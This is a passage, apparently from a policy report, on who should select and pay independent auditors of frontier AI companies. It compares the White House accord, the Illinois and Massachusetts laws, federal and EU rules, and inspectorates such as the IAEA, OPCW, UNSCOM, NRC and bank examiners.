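The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fee or the repeat visits. The repeat visits would also be harder to copy in AI. A technician can measure smoke again and compare the two numbers, but there is no similar measurement to repeat for a judgement that a model is unlikely to escape human control. A second team could still check whether a company ran a promised test before a release, and an auditor who expected such a check would have good reason to look carefully the first time.

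Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Almost any competent technician can sample a chimney's emissions, but METR and SecureBio study different risks, and neither could easily do the other's work.

### Company choice and the White House accord

The main American commitment to outside audits leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess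 the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The two-page text had no dates. The companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published them on December 3. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form its internal team by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls in place and aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline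 for finishing their work.

That left four weeks to hire an auditor in a field with perhaps 100 to 200 available specialists. A company in a hurry will probably turn to a firm it already uses. By then, OpenAI had presented its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, though none of them covers the company's controls as a whole.

In the United States, an audit committee of independent board members hires a listed company's financial auditor and sets its pay, so that the auditor does not owe the job to the managers whose work it checks. The AI companies could copy this at almost no cost. But they must have their auditors in place a month before their board committees have to meet, so at any company that doesn't already have such a committee, managers will probably choose the auditor.

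Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and who would profit from stricter rules, correctly points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that had helped design its controls. A reader who learns in January that all six companies have auditors will know very little about what those auditors can find out.

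The accord may still do some good. It gives safety staff a public promise to cite when managers resist an audit, and the text says legislators may eventually turn its measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was "a start".

### An industry body

A company could also leave the choice of auditor to an organisation run by the whole industry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that US brokerage firms have to join. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of its work, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced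 models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Shared funding would make an auditor less dependent on any one client. An examiner who criticised OpenAI would keep the job as long as the other members kept paying. The companies' expertise would also help the body write tests that kept up with new models, and the body could offer salaries that governments can't.

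But the comparison with FINRA is imperfect. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can do it much harm by threatening to leave. A body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paid for equally would lose a third of its budget if one of them left. The three companies also share some interests, such as keeping training methods secret and avoiding long release delays, and a body they ran might be lenient on those points. A government agency with real power over the body could correct this, but it would need staff who understood the work well enough to tell when the body was too lenient.

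### Licensed auditors

Under a licensing system, a government decides which firms are competent and independent enough to audit AI companies, and each company then hires one of them. US bills on independent verification organisations take this approach, as does the six House members' proposal for accredited security auditors.

A licence would deal with Desai's objection, because every auditor would have to meet the same minimum standard and could lose its licence for poor work. But auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because a company could pick whichever licensed firm was known as the most lenient.

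The shortage of specialists could make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. If the law required audits and only three or four firms held a licence, a firm with a waiting list would have little to fear from an angry client. But there are also very few clients. An evaluator that worked for two frontier AI companies might depend on each for half its income, unless donors or a government also funded it.

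Licensing also takes time to set up. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), objected to the audits in a Massachusetts bill, saying that AI auditors had no widely recognised certification, licensing or oversight. They warned that the audits might become "process for process's sake". Their members include companies that would rather not face audits, but their description is accurate. The lack of standards is a better argument for creating them quickly than for abandoning the audits, since few people will build a certification scheme for audits that no company has to buy.

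### A neutral clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation in Washington, made the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly, so auditors would have no particular client to please.

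Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to having a federal agency do the audits, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed agencies to more political influence and made neutral technical oversight harder. Private auditors would do the audits under government supervision. They also want the fees to help new auditing firms enter the market.

The design is good, but the fees are opt-in, so a company that expected a tough auditor could stay out, and the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. Congress could make membership compulsory or offer companies something valuable for joining, such as exemption from state audits.

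The clearinghouse would also have few auditors to assign. In Gujarat the assignments could be random, but someone at the clearinghouse would have to match each AI audit to a group with the right knowledge and no disqualifying ties. For an audit of Anthropic's work on biological risks, perhaps two or three groups would qualify. Even with only two candidates, the clearinghouse would be worth having because a company could no longer drop a critical auditor.

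Most of the clearinghouse's own work would be administrative. Its staff would check for conflicts of interest, collect fees and keep a register, none of which requires an understanding of training runs. The clearinghouse could therefore make auditors more independent without taking many of them away from audits.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year need an audit. Smaller developers of such models must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

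Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses the auditor each year and may pay it, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. This would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in 2025. It is less clear whether Accenture, a large customer of Anthropic, could audit it, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

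The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The audit section doesn't expressly mention interviewing employees or testing models. Companies may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on site. These precautions make sense for the most sensitive secrets, but an auditor who could take no notes would struggle to write the detailed report the Act requires.

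That report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company then has 30 days to publish it. The company may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each removal. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. If they ask for access to the report, the company may still withhold the same kinds of information. Unlike METR's terms at Anthropic, the audit section does not give the auditor a right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

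Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by lawyers at Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in fines than it would have paid the auditor. Few large companies would break the law so openly, but the penalties are too small to deter one that badly wanted to hide something.

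Illinois could make its auditors more independent by amending its existing law. The Act already lets the state's emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and the agency sets each developer's share. Legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits themselves and have the agency choose the auditors.

### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may go further. On July 23 Senator Rush offered an amendment to an economic development bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The amendment would require a yearly compliance audit, worded much like the one in Illinois. It would also require an independent evaluation, at least every 120 days, of the catastrophic risks that a company's models pose.

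The evaluators would independently assess each type of risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would also review the company's latest risk report, including whether its reasoning was rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and state any disagreement with its conclusions. This is close to what METR has done voluntarily for Anthropic. The company would have to give them its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would publish their own report, which the company could still redact on the usual grounds.

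The company would choose its evaluators and could split the work among several specialised groups. Each group would first have to certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding sources and other recent work for the company. Unusually, the amendment would let a company pay its auditors and evaluators, at market rates, only if the state had not set up another source of funding. The attorney general would have to arrange government or pooled funding if legislators approved the spending. The attorney general would also have to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing and support new evaluation groups.

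The attorney general would have a year to develop this plan, but the audits and evaluations could start sooner, so companies would probably choose and pay their own auditors and evaluators at first. The attorney general could also publish ratings of the evaluators, based partly on their record of finding real problems and partly on feedback from AI companies, academics and the public. Ratings would help new groups become known, but letting companies rate their evaluators would give the evaluators another reason to please them.

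The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that on July 24 the Senate passed its version of the bill, which includes provisions on independent evaluators. The House had already voted 148 to 2 for a version with no rules on frontier AI. A committee of six legislators has been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30, but one member said in early December that the committee might not finish all the bills before it. The bill dies if the two chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027.

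Anthropic and several AI safety groups support the Massachusetts Senate's AI provisions, while Google and OpenAI oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI complained about "fragmented oversight" and asked legislators to consider a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. It has a point about duplication, since three states with different rules could each require a separate report from the same few auditors. But the yearly audit is also much less demanding, because it checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the Massachusetts evaluators could conclude that the company was wrong about the danger.

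### Federal bills

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives. In *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, they describe a tiered national system in which the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. The bill would also require companies to embed outside evaluators, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. OpenAI backs the federal bill but opposes the Massachusetts version of the evaluator requirement. It dislikes fragmented oversight, so a single national rule would suit it.

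Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would reportedly involve spending $100 million a year. That is ten times the current budget of CAISI, the federal evaluation centre. If all of it went to evaluation, it could fund a public body about as large as the UK AI Security Institute.

Neither proposal is law. When the White House accord appeared, Duball said that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made earlier legislative ideas obsolete.

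### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act is already law. Developers of general-purpose models can help show that they comply with it by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission oversees. Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose severe, large-scale risks, but the companies find and appoint the evaluators themselves.

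The code lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the company looked early enough and found nobody suitable. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few specialists, but it also gives companies a legal excuse not to use any. A company that set unattractive terms might receive few applications and so qualify for the exception.

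However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the company's documents leave doubts about its compliance or if there are signs of a serious risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and the company has no say in who they are. The company must give access to the model, and it faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest single fine in Illinois.

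| Measure | Who selects | Who pays | How often | Access for outsiders | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Company | No schedule; hire by December 31 | Not defined | Voluntary; signed September 29 |
| Illinois law | Company | Company may pay | Yearly, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary, under company security rules | Signed July 6 |
| Massachusetts amendment | Company | Company, unless the state arranges other funding | Audit yearly; evaluation every 120 days | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to questions for evaluators | Senate bill in conference committee until January 5 |
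| FRONTIER Act | – | – | – | Embedded evaluators | Introduced in the House |
| EU code of practice | Company | – | With full model assessments, with exceptions | Enough to test the model | In force for companies that sign |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Commission | Commission | When it has grounds | Legal power to demand access | In force |

Under most of these measures, the company being audited still chooses its auditor. Legislators have paid more attention to what auditors may see and how often they visit than to who appoints them.

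They have also said little about what happens after a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear channels for telling others about a failed check. The Illinois auditor must recommend improvements, but the audit section doesn't require the company to adopt them.

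### When government should do the work itself

A public inspectorate removes the commercial pressure because the company can neither hire nor dismiss the inspectors. Trump has said he may set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But he also told reporters that models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Complexity is a good reason to hire skilled inspectors, and METR's work shows that outsiders can examine the models. It is harder to decide which parts of an audit a government should use its limited staff for.

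*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audit systems in nine industries, mainly in the United States. The cases include aircraft certification, the approval of medical software and radio equipment, nuclear plant cybersecurity and the accounts of listed companies. The paper divides any audit into three tasks: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government can do all three or leave some to private firms.

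They then propose three steps for deciding who should do what. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. In the nine industries, governments were more involved where these conditions held. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three tasks, whereas in radio device security, private firms collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. Governments were also more involved in industries that a few large companies dominated.

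The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This matters most for less critical audits, where a private firm that already has the staff may do the job faster and more cheaply. The last step is to combine the answers and assign each task to a suitable type of auditor.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could check company governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. They suggest keeping a pool of auditors and appointing firms from it according to their expertise. They propose funding the system with public money and industry fees.

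By this reasoning, an accounting firm would check the release records of the company that promised not to release a dangerous hacking model before its safeguards worked. A government team would examine the unreleased model, because a mistake could harm many people and a leak would be damaging.

As the study acknowledges, it shows how governments have arranged audits but not how well those arrangements work. Financial auditing, for instance, left a great deal to private firms before Enron collapsed. The study's assumption that a system works best when the type of auditor suits the risk is plausible, but the nine cases don't test it. The Gujarat experiment covers only one industry, but it measured whether audits became more truthful.

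Staffing is also a problem. As a first approximation, Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The British institute has reached that scale, but CAISSI and the EU's safety unit are far smaller. Until they grow, a government could leave most of the examining to private auditors but choose and pay them itself. This would copy the part of the Gujarat system that needs the fewest specialists.

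### The charge of regulatory capture

The companies are also trying to influence which of these systems governments adopt. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would make risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier AI companies. The government could block training runs that were too risky, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

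Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Large companies can bring this about by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The accusation has some merit. Anthropic already has METR in its offices and has started a billion-dollar evaluation partnership with Accenture, so compulsory evaluators would cost it less than a competitor with no such arrangements. It could also encourage legislators to base the rules for every company on its contract with METR, including the terms that suit Anthropic, such as its power to redact.

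But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company trying to control the regulator would be unlikely to want. Exemptions can also protect small competitors, as Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold for audits does. The accord that Trump prefers is at least as open to capture, because the companies choose their own auditors, are to meet regularly to set the standards and face no penalty for ignoring them.

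Congress could answer much of Sacks's objection by not letting AI companies appoint their own auditors. Anthropic would then have to accept auditors and terms chosen by others. If it still supported the law, the charge of regulatory capture would be much harder to defend.

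## How weapons inspectorates and other regulators recruit

For decades governments have sent inspectors into nuclear plants, missile factories, chemical works and banks, and the inspected party does not choose them. These inspectorates need people who understand the technology, and many of them learned it in the industry they later inspect. Weapons inspectorates have the further problem that an inspector may be loyal to a government.

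### Joining the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It advertises its inspector posts publicly. One vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), requires a degree in a field such as physics or engineering with a nuclear specialisation, at least five years of relevant experience and excellent English. Experience inside nuclear facilities is desirable. The agency may check candidates' backgrounds, and recruits need medical clearance because they may work near radioactive material.

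Many recruits come from the nuclear industry or its regulators. An IAEA article with figures for 2009 describes a class of 13 that included a physicist from Mexico's nuclear safety commission, a former employee of British Nuclear Fuels and an engineer who had spent 20 years at Indonesia's atomic energy agency. Critics of AI evaluators object to similar ties. Such ties matter less at the IAEA because any one employer runs only a small share of the world's nuclear sites, and the agency can send other inspectors to the sites run by a recruit's former employer.

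New inspectors now train for six months before they start work. In 2009 the course took three months. It taught recruits the law behind their powers, how to use measuring equipment and how to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and it ended with a practice inspection at an operating power plant. The agency advertised in April 2025 for a course that ran until August 2026, so it took about 16 months to fill a vacancy with a trained inspector.

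The pay is low by AI standards. For the 2025 intake, the IAEA offered a tax-free salary starting at $64,121 plus a cost-of-living adjustment of $38,344, about $102,000 in total, with further help for rent and schooling. METR's minimum for researchers is nearly three times as much, though before tax. Even so, the IAEA clearly has people to choose from. Its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy over two years, though this covers all the agency's professional posts and many of the applicants were probably unsuitable.

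It has more trouble paying for them. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 professional posts were vacant, 55 more than two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed recruitment. METR, by contrast, is short of people rather than money. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) suggests that this is because arms control bodies recruit from fields with few private employers, whereas AI companies would want to hire most of the people who could inspect them.

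An IAEA inspector's first contract lasts three years. The agency's *Professional staff* describes a rotation policy under which professionals normally stay for no more than seven years. The agency says rotation returns trained people to their home countries and brings in fresh knowledge, but it doesn't mention the risk of inspectors growing too close to the plants they inspect.

The agency also seems to make many exceptions to its seven-year limit. In June 2025, 859 of its professional staff were more than seven years from retirement. If they all had to leave after seven years, and the last contract usually lasted two years, about 245 of them would have been on a final contract, but the agency counted 83.

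Under its statute, the IAEA recruits for competence first but also seeks staff from as many countries as possible. Countries with little nuclear industry have few people with the required experience, so since 1983 the IAEA has run a traineeship aimed mainly at their graduates and junior professionals. Governments nominate the candidates. The next course starts in February 2027 and lasts about eight months, according to the IAEA (2026). Trainees may later join the agency or their own country's regulator.

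### How 275 inspectors cover the world's nuclear sites

The IAEA has just over 275 inspectors, according to its latest published staffing figures. In 2023 they covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, or about five each. They carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, which took 14,302 days, or about 52 days per inspector. The safeguards department had 848 staff, including about two people for every inspector who analysed samples, maintained equipment, studied satellite images or did other support work.

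The amount of fieldwork has changed little since. The IAEA reported over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 sites in 2024, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the agency's 2025 figure at nearly 3,000.

The agency's work has grown faster than its staff. It had 250 inspectors in 2009, and that number has since risen by about 10%. Since 2010, the number of sites has risen by 17% and the quantity of nuclear material by 37%. Equipment has made up some of the difference. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities remotely. Inspectors can tell from an intact seal that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so the agency doesn't need to keep anyone there to watch it.

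This works because much of the job is counting and measuring. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what the state has reported, then weigh items or take samples to confirm that the material is there. The IAEA compares this to auditing a bank. Finding material that a state has hidden is much harder. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly inside sites it had declared to the agency.

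### Who can refuse an IAEA inspector, and who pays

A state can turn down an individual inspector. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency's director general sends the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board of governors. Under an additional protocol, which 142 states had in force by mid-2024, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

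A state can do serious harm to inspections by rejecting experienced inspectors, as Iran showed in 2023. It exercised its formal right to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors who, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made up about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for the country. The agency could send others, but they would have needed time to learn what their predecessors knew about Iran's plants.

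A state can also close a site to all inspectors. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but not to the damaged ones. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Iran still wanted to keep key sites closed until it had a final agreement with the United States, while Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, insisted that an interim accord already required access. Inspectors can't force their way in, but if a treaty requires access, other governments can punish a refusal as a breach.

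Member states pay for the IAEA's inspections. The regular safeguards budget was €162 million in 2023, and voluntary contributions added €28 million. According to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget covers inspections, while improvements to equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary support.

Plant operators can't cut the pay of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, but governments can. The United States and China are due to contribute 45% of the agency's annual budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary in the Australian publication Pearls and Irritations. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned in June 2026 that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments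 soon. Both countries have nuclear weapons and choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, so they probably aren't paying late to punish inspectors. But an inspectorate that relies on two members for almost half its money can run short when they pay late, whatever their reasons.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it has about 100 inspectors, and inspectors there and at the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year.

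The OPCW recruits inspectors by speciality. Security Talent's *Inspector P-3*, a copy of a vacancy notice, sets separate requirements for chemists, chemical production technologists, munitions specialists, and health and safety specialists. A production technologist needs five years' experience with an advanced degree or seven with a first degree. A munitions specialist can qualify without a degree, through certified training and 11 years' experience, because people who have worked on making old shells safe may not have gone to university.

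The OPCW keeps all its inspectors in one pool and trains them to work on different kinds of mission (OPCW, *Inspectorate Division*). A team leader may manage up to 16 inspectors. The initial course takes about three months. Seven new inspectors completed a 14-week course (OPCW, 2020), and ten completed a 12-week course (OPCW, 2021).

Professional staff at the OPCW start on a two-year contract and must leave after seven years in total. *Inspector* (2017), another of its vacancy notices, describes the OPCW as a "non-career organisation", and the limit still applied in 2024. To keep 100 inspectors under this rule, the OPCW has to replace at least 14 a year on average, more than either of those classes supplied. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain. The OPCW has advertised a "rehire" post for team leaders, which suggests it wants back some of the people it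 had to let go.

Member states can reject OPCW inspectors too, but only in advance. Under the treaty, a state accepts everyone on the OPCW's list unless it objects in writing within 30 days. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't have anyone removed from the team. Otherwise a state could wait to see who was coming and reject whoever knew most about the site.

### Thirteen years beside a missile plant

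The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors, rather than a neutral inspectorate, to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Each side could keep up to thirty resident inspectors at one of the other's factories. For thirteen years, Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah.

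The inspectors worked for their own governments, and military officers led them. According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists' website, a Soviet colonel arrived in Utah with the first 22-man team on July 2, 1988. The Soviet inspectors later moved into new apartments in a suburb about eight miles from the plant.

INF Treaty inspectors had a narrow task, and for much of it the ability to take measurements was more useful than knowledge of rocket engines. According to FAS, the American team could patrol the perimeter, run monitoring equipment, watch the exits and inspect certain railcars as they left. In Utah, Soviet inspectors checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

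Nobody expected these inspectors to be neutral. The US government trusted the Americans at Votkinsk because they were on its side, and it kept a close watch on the Soviet inspectors in Utah. General Lajoie, who ran the American side of the inspections, said that escorts would always accompany the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", according to FAS. Each side also had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, since if Soviet officials obstructed the Americans at Votkinsk, American officials could do the same in Utah. The two sides often discussed whether they were treating each other's inspectors equally.

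Countries usually inspect each other when a treaty has only two members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who want a new international inspectorate for AI, studied 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the members inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time, roughly ten times the rate in two-country treaties. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise, and a country can dismiss a rival's findings more easily than a neutral body's.

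### Experts on loan in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Although UNSCOM was an international body, most of its experts came from governments. A January 1999 press report archived by Global Policy Forum says it had no budget within the UN system and depended on handouts, especially from Washington. WSWS's *Inspectors or spies* (1998), an article on a socialist website that drew on The Washington Post, says the vast majority of UNSCOM's 160 technical experts came from governments that had fought Iraq, and most of them were still on their home government's payroll.

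Borrowing staff from governments had advantages. UNSCOM needed experts quickly, few people outside governments knew how to make biological weapons or long-range missiles, and the UN didn't have to pay them. The borrowed staff also got results. In 1995, under pressure from UNSCOM, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

But a borrowed expert had two employers, and Iraq accused the inspectors of spying and expelled UNSCOM's American members in November 1997. In early 1999, American press reports suggested that Iraq had been partly right. A Washington Post article from that March, quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, reported that US intelligence had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, had denied in January that his inspectors were spies. A spokesman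 for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the allegations, if true, would damage the UN's disarmament work worldwide.

Åke Sellström, a Swedish former UNSCOM inspector, said after the agency had closed that some colleagues had probably spied for their governments. He recalled that one had made too many copies of documents and that others had gone to their embassies at night, the NZ Herald reports. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never went back.

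In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its first weapons inspectorate for Iraq, with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Under the organisational plan published by the UN (2000), most of the staff were UN employees, who may not seek or take instructions from any government under the UN Charter. A small share of the revenue from Iraq's oil exports funded the commission, according to the UN. Iraq was in effect paying its own inspectors, but it could not cut their pay or dismiss them.

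UNMOVIC also recruited people directly. A British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government when it planned to hire British nationals, or describe their qualifications (Hansard, 2002).

Because Iraq was still refusing inspections, UNMOVIC kept a small permanent staff and a longer list of people on call. In June 2002 it had 58 inspection professionals on its payroll and 230 experts available at short notice, according to StrategyPage (2002), a military news site. Its training course took a month. The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* described a team of 270 people from 44 countries, 10% of them American and only a quarter of them UNSCOM veterans. Limiting the number of veterans made the team look more independent but left it with fewer people who had inspected Iraqi sites before.

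The new rules did not end the suspicion. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Saddam Hussein accused UNMOVIC of "pure intelligence work" in January 2003 and that the UN rejected the charge. According to MacAskill, in *Blix*, an American official had shown Blix photographs that Blix believed could only have come from his own office. Blix thought a leak by a member of staff was unlikely but possible, and admitted that he did not have complete control of everyone. UNMOVIC's staff no longer depended on their governments for pay, but they could still feel loyal to those governments or hope to work for them later.

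The Security Council disbanded UNMOVIC in 2007. According to The Herald, discussions about keeping its expertise together for use in other countries came to nothing. Any future commission would have to start by finding people with that expertise again.

### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees the country's nuclear plants, began placing its own staff at them in a 1974 trial, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. It now has two resident inspectors at each operating plant and sends teams of specialists from its regional offices. To qualify, a resident inspector must complete training courses, pass an assessment of readiness to work at a site and pass a practical assessment by a board. Plant owners pay for most of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, but they have no say in who inspects them.

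Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, and their neighbours may work there. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. NRC inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in companies on a list that includes plant owners. Some NRC employees have broken the rules on shares, so the agency also has to check compliance.

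To keep its inspectors objective, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits how long each can spend at one plant. In September 2025 it raised the limit from seven years to ten because of "continued difficulty" in filling the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). It also asked its staff to assess later whether this and other changes had worked.

In 2025 the NRC also steered inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each procedure, which cut inspection hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC has since made some of its regional team inspections smaller and less frequent, partly to save on travel and staff. More of the oversight will therefore fall to the two resident inspectors, who may have known the plant's employees for up to ten years. A visiting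 team is more likely to notice a problem that the residents have got used to.

The NRC's best-known lapse involved the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would probably have revealed the cavity sooner. The agency's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the company expense had largely driven that decision. Moving the resident inspectors more often would not have helped, because senior officials made the decision.

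### Examiners inside large banks

Dario Amodei compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The largest American banks have many more of these supervisors than a nuclear plant has resident inspectors. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had about 40 more. Their combined number is roughly the same as the number of inspectors the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has worldwide.

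Even so, the more than 100 examiners in place did not prevent the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank more than $6 billion that year. A US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had withheld information about the trading from the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up on warning signs.

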